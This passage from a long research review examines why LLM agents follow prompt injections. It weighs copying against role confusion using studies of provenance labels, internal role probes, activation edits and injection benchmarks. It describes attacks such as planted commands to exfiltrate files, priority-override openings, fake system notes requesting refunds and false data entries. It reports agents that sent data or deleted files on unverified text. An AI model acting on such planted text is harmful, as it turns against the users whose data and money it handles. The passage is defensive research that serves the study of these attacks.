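A straight line fitted to the effect in all six models would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against using it. The models that run most agents today are far outside the tested range, so the effect may be absent in them. The mixed results of the follow-up with board games and puzzles also suggest that the effect is not universal.

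The experiment also had no attacker, and the copied text was already written as an action. An account number in a lookup result is only one value, and the agent would still have to decide to make a payment.

### The same statement from a trusted or untrusted source

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied text closer to what an attacker might plant. They built 450 tasks that required an agent to choose its next tool call. Each task included a request, trusted evidence that pointed to one correct action, and other material such as outdated notes or another customer's record. They scored the tool choice and two argument values separately, for a total of 1,350 answers.

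Each full prompt contained one added statement, labeled as coming from either a trusted, current source or an untrusted, external one. The two prompts in each pair differed only in this label. Some statements supported the right answer, and others competed with it. For example, in one task where the agent should have exchanged an item, the competing statement was an instruction to cancel the order. The prompt also explained which sources could authorize an action.

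An answer's score was the sum of its tokens' log-odds, log(*q* / (1 − *q*)). On average across four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, competing text lowered the right answer's score by 2.079 when the text was marked trusted and by 1.098 when it was marked untrusted. Sums of log-odds are not directly comparable with Gumaan's figures, which are in nats.

For a one-token answer, a drop of 1.098 divides the odds by about 3, and a drop of 2.079 divides them by about 8. If a model is 90% likely to give the right answer, the odds are 9 to 1. The untrusted statement would reduce them to 3 to 1 (75%), and the trusted one would reduce them to 9 to 8 (53%). If the odds started at 999 to 1, the model would still be 99.7% likely to give the right answer after the untrusted statement. Text can therefore clearly affect scores while changing few actions.

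The untrusted label removed about half of the competing statement's effect, with reductions ranging from 29% in Qwen3-4B to 61% in Llama-3.3-70B. The presence claim predicts that a new label changes nothing, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining effect is consistent with the claim, but the competing statements also recommended something, and a model might give an untrusted recommendation some weight because of its meaning. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to use the same strings in a statement that recommended nothing.

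Changing the label also affected what the models did. Liao and colleagues had five models write out their actions, and switching the label changed 5.4% of answers when the statement competed with the right answer and 1.7% when it supported the right answer. In the competing cases, marking the statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of answers and made 1.2% wrong.

These percentages measure the effect of the label. Adding the untrusted statement itself to prompts raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. The effect varied widely between models, with the error rate rising from 20.5% to 28.1% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but falling slightly, from 3.6% to 3.0%, in Qwen3-4B.

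Explaining which sources could authorize an action also reduced errors caused by untrusted competing text, from 14.9% of cases to 9.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two models, and in one, a Mistral model, errors fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. A rule about sources can evidently work where Gumaan's instruction not to repeat did not, although the models and tasks were very different. The labels in this experiment were always accurate, but an attacker could write a false one. Liao and colleagues did not test whether models can tell where text came from by the tool that returned it.

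### Removing the evidence for the right answer

A trusted lookup might hide the influence of other text, because the agent has a good answer and uses it. Liao and colleagues therefore took away evidence and watched what the agent did. For each piece of evidence that supported the right answer, they compared three prompts:

1. the full prompt
2. the prompt without that piece of evidence
3. the prompt without that piece and without any unauthorized text that suggested a different answer

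They looked for cases where the model was right with the first prompt, wrong with the second and right again with the third. In one such case, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, and an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two when the prompt included both, four without the authorization, and two again without either.

This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, with rates of 0.5% to 4.1% for individual models. In these cases the model appears to have used the unauthorized text in place of the missing evidence. The test does not show which piece of text was responsible, because the third prompt removes all of the competing text at once.

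The results for Qwen3-4B suggest caution about the size of the harm. The model answered the second and third prompts differently in 24.4% of cases, but its error rates were almost the same, at 27.4% and 27.3%. Removing the unauthorized text therefore spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The model often had no sound basis for an answer because key evidence was missing, and the leftover text affected its choice of answer more than its accuracy.

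The tasks deliberately mixed authorized and unauthorized material, so these rates are not estimates for agents in ordinary use. The labels also involved judgment. In a sample of 300 answers, the consensus of outside annotators matched the original labels 78.9% of the time.

### False claims in frontier models

Frontier models also give more weight to sources that seem reliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added a statement in favor of a wrong option and varied only its stated source.

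The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the statement came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, but for most models, a user's report that the tool had returned the same answer was nearly as persuasive. This suggests the models were responding mainly to how strong the evidence seemed.

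The models answered correctly when the wrong option appeared only in the question, so having the string in the context was not enough to mislead them. The added statement repeated that option, and the repetition may have had some effect of its own. But repetition cannot explain why the same claim had more influence when it was attributed to a better source.

The models differed widely in how easily they changed their answers. In a broader test, which also included cases where the suggested answer was correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A model that resists false claims may therefore also resist useful corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested only answers to questions, not whether the models would act on the claims with a tool.

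### Flawed code as an example to follow

Insecure code is another way to test the presence claim, because it contains no instructions or assertions. If a model tends to reproduce whatever is in its context, it should repeat a security flaw from example code in the code it writes.

In *SoK*, a review of security in AI coding tools that includes new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat the type of flaw in code they are shown, and found no significant effect. For each of 200 flawed C and C++ functions, they showed six models either the flawed version or a patched one and asked for a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw.

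The flaw was detected in 48.7% of functions written after a flawed example and in 45.4% of those written after a patched one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across models and was not close to statistically significant in any of them (smallest p = 0.316). Results were similar with three other prompts, including one with an instruction to follow exactly the same patterns.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does little to rule out a small one. With 200 functions in each group, the gap for a single model would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant, and the difference was in the same direction for all six models. The main prompt also told the models not to copy the example's exact logic, and a patched function usually shares most of its text with the flawed one.

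A newer study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found clear effects when the existing code was relevant to the task. It gave coding agents identical tasks and varied only the security of other code in the project. In one setting, the agent wrote a new web application alongside finished applications that it did not need for the task. Insecure existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with having no existing applications. In the other setting, the agent filled in a missing part of a real C or C++ project that had similar code elsewhere, and the average gap between projects with secure and insecure versions of that code was 35.4%.

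Agents based on strong recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the effect in the C and C++ projects. Warnings about existing code reduced the effect but did not stop it, and an instruction to follow the existing style increased it. Neighboring applications made little difference when their flaws were of a type that could not occur in the new application.

When asked to explain their insecure choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choices, but they fit the pattern. Wu and colleagues asked for something different from the example, while Sun and colleagues gave agents a task for which the existing code was a natural template. The agents also went well beyond repeating a string, because they adapted a method to a new place.

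### What the results mean for the presence claim

Only the failed-call experiment comes close to isolating the effect of a string's presence, and the effect was large in the small models it tested. In the experiments with larger models, influential text usually gave the model a reason to use it, such as a recommendation, an endorsement or a solution to a similar problem. The effect was small or undetectable when that reason was weak, as with code for an unrelated problem or flaws that could not occur in the new program. The presence claim may therefore be true of large models only in a weak form, where a string's presence makes the agent slightly more likely to use it and matters mainly when the agent is already close to choosing it.

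This suggests that Mallory's number would have little effect on an agent about to pay Alice if it merely appeared in the lookup result. It would be more dangerous if it came with a note that Alice had changed banks, which would give the agent some reason to use it, or if Alice's own number were missing, which would leave the agent without a better one.

An experimenter could test this directly with Gumaan's split by putting Mallory's number in a tool result in three ways: in a neutral record, in a note that presents it as Alice's number, and in an order to pay it. The neutral record would measure the surface-form effect, and the other two would show how much the note and the order add. The calculation needs the probability of every token in the payment call, which is unavailable for many closed models. For those, the experimenter would have to run each version many times and count how often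 the agent tried to pay Mallory.

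## Measurements inside the model during injection

The main alternative to copying as an explanation of prompt injection is *role confusion*, a more specific version of the role claim, in which the model mistakes planted text for something its user wrote. Researchers have looked for this mistake inside models under attack and tried to undo it by changing the models' internal states. This requires full access to the model, so they use open-weight models. The largest model studied has 120 billion parameters, and the most detailed results come from models with 4 to 8 billion. The closed models behind many commercial agents may work differently.

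### Measuring perceived role

Ye and colleagues measured how models represent source role with *role probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. To train them, they put the same passages of neutral web text inside five kinds of tag: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's reply. Because only the tags differed, the probe could not learn to distinguish the roles by style, as it could if trained on ordinary conversations, where user messages and tool results are written differently. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role *Userness*.

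They then applied the probes to text whose style and tags disagreed. In 200 real conversations, they put the users' messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in all four models, although it should have dropped to almost zero if models judged role by tags. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The result was similar for reasoning text. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

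Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent style and tags as the same internal feature, and that style overrides the tags when the two conflict. The probes show that the two representations overlap, but a model could also represent the tags separately in a way these probes don't detect.

### Perceived role and attack success

To relate perceived role to attack success, Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarize, each containing a planted command to send out a private file. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In 626 attempts on a chat model, they measured how strongly planted text registered as the model's own reasoning. Success rose with this measure, from 9% to 90%.

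The agent experiment is strong evidence against the presence claim as a complete explanation. The command contained the same strings every time, so the agent had the same material to copy whether the attack failed or succeeded. The case for role confusion is less direct, because text that makes a command look like the user's may also make it more persuasive in other ways. Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the source that the surrounding text claimed, but they measured Userness without changing it directly inside the model.

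Other researchers have since reused the probes. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained gates that adjust gpt-oss-20b's attention to untrusted text, and the Userness of injected text in AgentDojo fell. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested role probes as injection detectors and reports less consistent results, with AUROCs from 0.631 to 0.822 on two models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test measured how closely text in user messages resembled the system role, so it is only a rough check on the Userness result.

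A model might also recognize a text's source and act on the text anyway. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave agents a memory containing a colleague's casual request to delete files, which included a reason but claimed no authority. Each of the ten models complied in at least 71 of 150 trials, and at least one complied in all 150. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, so the agents may simply have considered the request reasonable. Leong did not probe these models for perceived role, but the result suggests that an agent can act on unverified text without mistaking its author for the user.

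### Distinguishing instructions from data

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes an instruction from data when the formatting gives no clue. Each command, such as a sum to calculate, appeared both as a user's request and in a note the user wanted summarized. They combined 60 commands with six sets of wordings, the two roles, and versions with and without quotation marks, which gave 1,440 prompts per model. Their probe used the model's state at the last token before its response.

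The strictest test reversed the association between role and quotation marks after training. A probe that relied on the marks would have failed, but this one reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

Formatting therefore doesn't explain the result. But the two roles also require different actions from the model, calculating in one case and summarizing in the other. Its state just before responding probably contains information about what it will do next, and the probe may be detecting that.

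Leong's experiments show that a probe can easily appear to detect the source of a text when it is detecting the wording. In four open-weight models, the probes identified source-format markers with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance without the markers. In a stricter test on two large models, which controlled for formatting, the probes separated user text from retrieved text with 95% to 100% accuracy, but they separated two wordings attributed to the same source just as well. Yu and colleagues' probes were better at distinguishing source from wording, with AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.943 on sets of wordings not seen in training.

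A readable signal may also have no effect on behavior. Leong shifted the internal states of seven open-weight models along the source-format direction, and the output changed in none of 1,895 trials. This is weak evidence that the signal has no effect, because the scoring counted any mention of the tool's name, even in a refusal, and in five of the models Leong could not show that the method could change behavior. It remains unclear whether these source cues influence tool calls.

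### Patching along the role direction

Yu and colleagues did manage to change tool choices. They first calculated a *role direction*, *d*, by subtracting the average state for data from the average state for instructions and scaling the result to length one. They then took 100 pairs of requests, in which one request needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. Let *h* be the state in the run they wanted to change and *h*\* the state at the same point in the other run. They compared two patches:

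- role patch: *h* + [*d* · (*h*\* − *h*)] *d*
- remainder patch: *h* + (*h*\* − *h*) − [*d* · (*h*\* − *h*)] *d*

The role patch transfers only the part of the difference along *d*, and the remainder patch transfers the rest. In layers 18 to 22 of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, the role patch switched the tool in 82% to 98% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for the remainder patch. In layers 8 to 16, the role patch never switched the tool, although probes could already detect role in those layers.

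The result is odd because both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions and so had the same role, yet the role direction carried most of the difference between asking for the weather and asking for a sum. The direction probably also contains information about the action the model is about to take, which was the concern about the probe. Yu and colleagues say that the patch does not show how an unmodified model uses the direction. The patch shows even less about whether the model uses the direction to decide whose instructions to follow.

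### Did the ability to copy stay intact?

Yu and colleagues also developed an edit that needs no second run:

*h* ← *h* − λ · max(0, *h* · *d* − *m*) · *d*

Here *m* is the average position of benign prompts along *d*, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit leaves states at or below the average unchanged and moves states above it back along *d*, moving them more the further above it they were.

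A test of the edit used function calls with six tools and tool outputs that contained a planted argument, such as an attacker's email address. The edit reduced how often Qwen-2.5-7B used the planted argument from 88.2% of cases to 12.4%. On clean tool outputs, the share of correct arguments fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.2%.

These figures suggest that the edited model could still copy but no longer copied the attacker's value, though the test does not quite establish this. The 91.2% comes from tool outputs without an attack, where the edit probably changed the model's internal state less. Some of the correct arguments may also have come from the user's request, so the figure does not isolate copying from tool results. The 12.4% counts only calls with the planted argument, so a misspelled attempt to use the attacker's address could have counted as resistance. The edit is unlikely to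 have caused a general breakdown, because 97.6% of the model's calls were still valid, compared with 98.1% before.

Another test of the same edit weakly supports the idea that it left the model's ability to copy intact. The success rate of attacks based on a verbatim string fell from 100% to 50%, while the rates for two attacks that asked for a short fixed reply fell from 83% to between 17% and 33%. The edited model could evidently still reproduce some planted strings. The percentages seem to come from only a handful of cases per attack, so the difference between attacks may be noise.

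A better test would put Alice's and Mallory's numbers in the same lookup result and apply the edit. If the agent then paid Alice correctly, the edit would have changed which number the agent used without damaging its ability to copy.

### Position, setting and length of run

In AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues used a different direction, the average state in runs where the attack succeeded minus the average where it failed. They applied the edit at different positions in the same 96 runs. The table gives the attack success rates.

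| Position of the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Planted text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The same change at a random token had almost no effect, so the edit does more than disturb the model. But the original role direction did not work in AgentDojo. In 240 other runs in the Slack environment, attack success was 33.8% with that direction, 34.6% without an edit, and 34.2% with a random direction. The direction based on attack outcomes reduced attack success to 21.2%. That direction may reflect any difference between successful and failed attacks, so its effect is not specific evidence for role confusion.

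The effective directions also transferred poorly between settings. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs reduced attacks there from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. A direction learned by comparing trusted with untrusted memory text reduced attacks through stored memory from 62.4% to 18.5% and did little elsewhere. Even within AgentDojo, a direction learned from Slack reduced attacks in the office workspace only from 31.2% to 30.5%.

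The probes found a signal of role that is shared across settings, because they could still detect role after Yu and colleagues removed the information about the setting (AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958). But if this signal controlled obedience everywhere, an edit that worked in one setting should have helped in the others. Perhaps models use the signal differently in each setting, or perhaps it does not determine their actions.

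The edits were also less effective in longer runs. When Yu and colleagues edited one token in layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks still succeeded in 84.1% of runs with three or more steps, compared with about 25% of one-step runs. Editing the whole tool output reduced attack success across all runs from 54.2% to 32.3%. Planted text stays in the context, where the agent can read it again at every step, so changing the agent's state at one point may not be enough.

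### Where compliance becomes changeable

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers where changing a model's state can stop it from complying with an attack. They told five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to act as a company's customer service agent, and users then tried to make the models abandon that role. When a model complied, they reran it, replacing its state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it had resisted. The *flip rate* is the share of these reruns in which the model resisted.

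In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could detect an attack from the first layer with at least 80% accuracy. Replacing the state had little effect until layer 19, and the flip rate peaked at 91.7% in layer 24. Across models, the flip rate in the main experiments peaked at 77% to 92%, always in the later part of the network.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. They used prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed, so differences between prompts could not explain the results. Substituting the resistant state raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%. Substituting the average state from compliant runs left it at 54%, and a random change of the same size reduced it to 15%. The effect is therefore specific to the resistant state, although that state may mostly contain a polite refusal that the model then writes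 out.

Replacing the whole state at layer 24 produced a flip rate of 90.5%, but replacing only the output of that layer's attention heads, or only its MLP output, produced a rate of 21.4% in each case. Most of the signal had already arrived from earlier layers, so layer 24 does not seem to be where the model makes the decision. Copying heads in that layer are therefore unlikely to be the main source of compliance, but earlier heads could have contributed.

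The results for indirect injection were less clear. Wen and colleagues planted instructions in simulated retrieved documents and replaced the model's internal state with the average resistant state from the same set of prompts. The flip rate was 43.3%, the same as with a random change. In a separate set of 44 successful attacks, substituting the resistant state from direct attacks gave a flip rate of 95.5%. Wen and colleagues think the documents' varied topics blurred the first average. If so, the result depends heavily on which runs supply the replacement.

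The method failed when Wen and colleagues tried it on agents, running Mistral-7B on InjecAgent, where 36 of 62 attacks succeeded, and AgentDojo, where 10 of 24 did. A probe perfectly separated injected tool results from clean ones, but in every layer, replacing the state at a single token worked no better than a random change. Yu and colleagues got large effects from single-token edits in AgentDojo, but they used other models and a direction built from attack outcomes. Those differences may explain the disagreement, or it may come from the small number of successful attacks on Mistral-7B. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision is spread over several steps, which would also fit the weaker effects of edits in Yu and colleagues' longer runs.

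Reasoning may also spread the decision out. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, the peak flip rate was only 21%. Many current agents reason before they act, so the clear result in layer 24 may not apply to them.

### One injected tool call

Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* examines a few attacks in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, used *attribution graphs*, which estimate how strongly each internal feature influences later features and the output. In the first example, the agent had already made one legitimate tool call, and the result of that call contained the injection.

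The graph led from the injected call back to the marker that opened the earlier legitimate call. The same two tokens came before both markers, the pattern that induction heads continue. Zenity Labs therefore suggested that the model was repeating its earlier behavior of calling a tool. If so, unlike in the account-number example, the agent would be copying the form of its own previous action, and the attacker would only need to influence what the new call did.

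Zenity Labs then noticed that induction alone could not explain the attack's success, because all 544 prompts in the dataset had the same structure but the attack succeeded in only some of them. Changing the features linked to the planted text did not settle the question. Strengthening them reduced the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, and reversing them also reduced it, to 45.7%.

Attacks succeeded much less often across the dataset when the tool result was put in a message with its own role. This suggests that role markers have some influence, at least in this model, even though style outweighed them in Ye and colleagues' probes. Each graph describes only one run, and much of the influence passed through features that Zenity Labs could not interpret.

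### The missing test

No study appears to have disabled a model's copying heads and then measured prompt injection in an agent. Yu et al. and Wen et al. changed states that combine the output of many heads. Shilov et al. adjusted individual heads but did not identify which ones copy. In the closest result, from *IterInject* (2026), blocking attention to planted text in one band of layers made 9 of 28 successful AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3.5-27B fail, compared with 3 or 4 in other bands. A model that can't attend to a passage can neither copy it nor follow its instructions, so this result does not show whether the attacks relied on copying or role confusion.

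An experimenter could block only the copying heads' attention to the planted text, so that they can still copy from everywhere else. Disabling the heads altogether would probably be too crude, because an agent also copies tool names and argument names from its system prompt and might not be able to write a valid call without those heads. The experimenter would have to choose the heads again for each token, because the active retrieval heads change as the model writes. The experimenter should also avoid blocking any head that helps represent the task, and compare the results with those from blocking the same number of random heads.

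If the agent then stopped trying to pay Mallory, instead of only getting her number wrong, that would be the first direct evidence for the presence claim from an agent under attack. Attacks that don't require copying a value would be a useful check, because if they succeeded less often, that would suggest the blocked heads did more than copy.

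## What injection benchmarks show about copying

Injection benchmarks cover far more attacks than the studies of model internals do, and they include the closed models behind many commercial agents. But they mostly record whether an attack worked, not why. Some count an attack as successful only if the agent copies the attacker's string, so their success rates can't show that copying makes attacks work.

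### When copying is part of the score

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested agents on 20 office scenarios, such as looking up meetings or summarizing a report. In each scenario, one tool result contained an instruction to do something with a target string, most often an attacker's email address. The attack counted as successful if that string appeared in an argument of certain tool calls, such as sending an email or changing permissions. The string never appeared in 20 runs without planted text, so a match is good evidence that the string came from the attack.

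Under this rule, every successful attack involves a copied string by definition. The rule can also misclassify a run. An agent that tried to email the attacker but got one character wrong would count as having resisted, and an agent that searched the web for a suspicious address would count as compromised because web search is on the list of tools.

String matching can also miss attacks in which the agent computes a value from the planted text. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case much like Alice's dinner bill. A user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and the planted text gives a false total. The agent sends half of that total, so the attacker's figure determines the payment but doesn't appear in it.

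Rashidi says InjecAgent used this scoring rule, but in that benchmark Zhan and colleagues scored attacks by which tools the agent called. Their 1,054 cases paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. An attack meant to do direct harm counted as successful if the agent called the harmful tool next. A data theft attack counted if the agent fetched the user's private data and then forwarded it with a messaging tool.

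Data theft takes two steps, fetching the data and sending it, which helps to separate starting an attack from filling in its details. GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of these cases, and when it did, it then sent the data 97.7% of the time. The attacker's main difficulty was getting the agent to start. This fits the claim that copying only supplies the details of an attack, but the presence of strings to copy may still have helped to start it.

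Many agent benchmarks now have a separate check for each attacker goal, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes of AgentDojo. The amount of copying required for an attack to succeed therefore varies within a single benchmark.

### Where the planted text appears

Rashidi also varied which tool result contained the planted text, from the first to the fifth. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The success rates at the five positions were 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%, with 20 runs at each. Most of the decline occurred because each scenario had a sequence of only three tools and the agent often finished before it reached the planted text, not because the agent was harder to divert later in its task.

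| Position of planted text | Attack succeeded | Agent reached the text but resisted | Agent finished first | Success among runs that reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

The last column is approximate, because Rashidi used the number of steps to infer whether the agent had reached the text, and agents sometimes called tools out of order. But most of the gap between the first two positions disappears in that column, and the later numbers are too small to establish a trend. The overall decline does not favor any of the three claims, because text that the agent has not read can't supply a value, make a string more likely or pass for an instruction.

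The attack had a 0% success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 at every position of the planted text. With the planted text in the first result, Haiku answered without calling any tools in 9 of 20 runs. In the other 11, it used at least one tool but did not follow the planted instruction. Haiku can presumably copy an email address, so the ability to copy is not enough to make an attack succeed.

### How the request is worded

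A better test of the presence claim keeps the string the same and changes the words around it. Rashidi did this with the planted text in the first tool result, keeping the target string and requested action the same in all four versions. The attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs with a plain instruction, 11 with a claim to help the user, 12 with a claim of official authority, and 15 with a new role for the agent.

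Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but compared the other versions only with the one that claimed authority. Applying the same test to the lowest and highest results, 5 and 15, gives p ≈ 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for all six possible comparisons. The wording therefore probably mattered, at least for this model.

Zhan and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They ran every InjecAgent case a second time, keeping the strings to copy the same but adding a stock opening that told the agent to prioritize the planted request. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 47% for GPT-4 and fell from 11.4% to 3.4% for Claude 2.

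The presence claim alone can't explain these differences. They fit the role claim if the wording affects whether a model takes the text as an instruction, but the wording may also have changed how reasonable the request seemed. Claude 2, for instance, may have recognized the stock opening as a sign of an attack.

### Requests that fit beside the user's task

An attack can also ask for something the agent can do without neglecting its user. In one test of 16 models, the user asked about the weather, and the tool result contained both the weather and a planted request involving a code word. A request to include the code word in the answer succeeded in 88.5% of 96 runs, while a request to give the code word instead of an answer succeeded in 34.4%. Both requests were calmly worded, and a more forceful version of the second did only slightly better, at 38.5%.

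The first figure may be inflated. A run counted as successful if the code word appeared and the model did not flag it, which is almost exactly what the compatible request asked for. Some models also reasoned that they were in a test and tried to guess what the tester wanted.

The code word was the same in both requests, so it can't explain the gap of 54 percentage points. The role claim alone doesn't predict the gap either, because both requests were equally clear instructions. A model might treat both as instructions but prioritize the user when it can't satisfy everyone.

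The same test included a support agent that could issue refunds. Every version of the planted text contained a request for a $500 refund, so the amount to copy never changed. The agent issued the refund in 1 of 48 runs when the request was a polite aside, in 24 when it looked like a routine system note, and in 9 when it came with an open instruction to ignore the refund policy. The rate may have been lower with the open instruction than with the system note because the models reacted to the stated policy violation, which would again be a response to the text's meaning.

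In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with unrelated goals to attacks that asked for a small error in the user's own task. For example, if the user wanted a recurring payment of 50, the planted instruction might ask for the right amount on the wrong date. The researchers left out injection positions the agent never read, which avoids the main problem with Rashidi's position results. Across seven models on AgentDojo, with up to three attempts per case, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, and attacks that asked for small errors succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4%.

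Attacks with an unrelated goal had to pass AgentDojo's own check of the environment, while attacks that aimed for a small error typically needed only a call to the right tool with matching key arguments. Because these success checks differed, Gong and colleagues don't conclude that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by making the request resemble the user's task.

The small errors were also more likely outputs even without the injection. On tasks without tools, Gong and colleagues used one model to measure how much less probable the attacker's output was than the correct one, given the task and the clean data. The median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for small errors than for unrelated goals. Under the weak form of the presence claim, a string makes a difference mainly when the agent is already close to choosing it. An agent about to schedule a payment may need only a slight push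 to get the date wrong, so these results could fit either the presence claim or the role claim.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that work through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The paper tested two models without added defenses.

| Type of attack | Qwen3.8-27B, any success in three runs | GPT-5.6-Luna, one run |
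|---|---|---|
| Diverts the agent from a task it can do without the planted text | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Claims that a harmful step is necessary for the task | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Replaces a value that the task needs, such as a recipient's address | 43.6% | 38.5% |

Attacks that presented a harmful step as part of the job succeeded about as often as attacks that supplied a value for the agent to copy, so fitting the user's task seems to matter more than supplying a value for it. However, the three sets used different tasks and websites, which may account for some of the differences. Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague, perhaps because the agent had less to check the planted text against.

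### Rates for leading models

Gong and colleagues tested six leading models on AgentDojo no later than September 2026, with up to three attempts per case. The models resisted most attacks with unrelated goals, but some still often made the small errors that an attacker asked for.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Small error in the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% |
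| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% |

Seip and colleagues also tried ten hard attacks on two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safety filters turned on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two. Both times it misjudged who had written an email and sent a sales report to the attacker, whose address resembled a colleague's.

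Attacks can succeed much more often in a realistic installation. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent called OpenClaw on a real machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models, which were older than those in the table. The overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

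All 15 attacks sent through a group chat succeeded against every model, and they made up 15 of the 18 successes against Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, the attack success rate would have been 1.9% (3 of 154) for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to OpenClaw's code, which labeled group messages as coming from the user and gave tool results a separate role. Attacks with the same five goals succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time when they arrived by email. This comparison is some of the best benchmark evidence for the role claim, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The group messages addressed the agent directly, while the emails used various disguises, so the wording may also have contributed to the difference.

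Zhao and colleagues mention that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on ART, a benchmark that came out of a public competition with 1.8 million attack submissions. Most of ART is private, so outsiders can't easily check how many of its attacks require copying a string.

### False data without a command

The role claim does not easily explain data injection, in which the planted text contains no instruction but is made to look like trustworthy data, such as an email sender's name. Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2. With no added defense, 49.1% succeeded.

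The highest rate was 50.0%, with a filter that screens incoming text for planted instructions. AgentDojo's instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no defense and at most 0.7% with any of the defenses. GPT-5.2 had evidently become good at refusing planted commands but not much better at judging which data to trust.

In these attacks, the model correctly treats the planted text as data but misidentifies its source. Like the false values in Tao and Yin's altered tool results, the attacks fit the supply claim but give little support to the presence claim.

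Another experiment by Choi and colleagues tests the presence claim more directly. They gave six models structured records and asked questions about them, and the attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. They then added an unpredictable marker to the names of the genuine fields and told the models to trust only fields with the marker. When the attacker didn't know about the marker, the success rate fell to at most 3.0%, even though the false values were still in the context.

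In full agent runs, the markers helped less, reducing attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%. Many of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a transaction in a history it was adding up. As with the false dinner total, the attacker's number changed the answer without having to appear in it, so a defense that looked only for copied strings would miss these attacks.

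### Attacks on a model's reasoning

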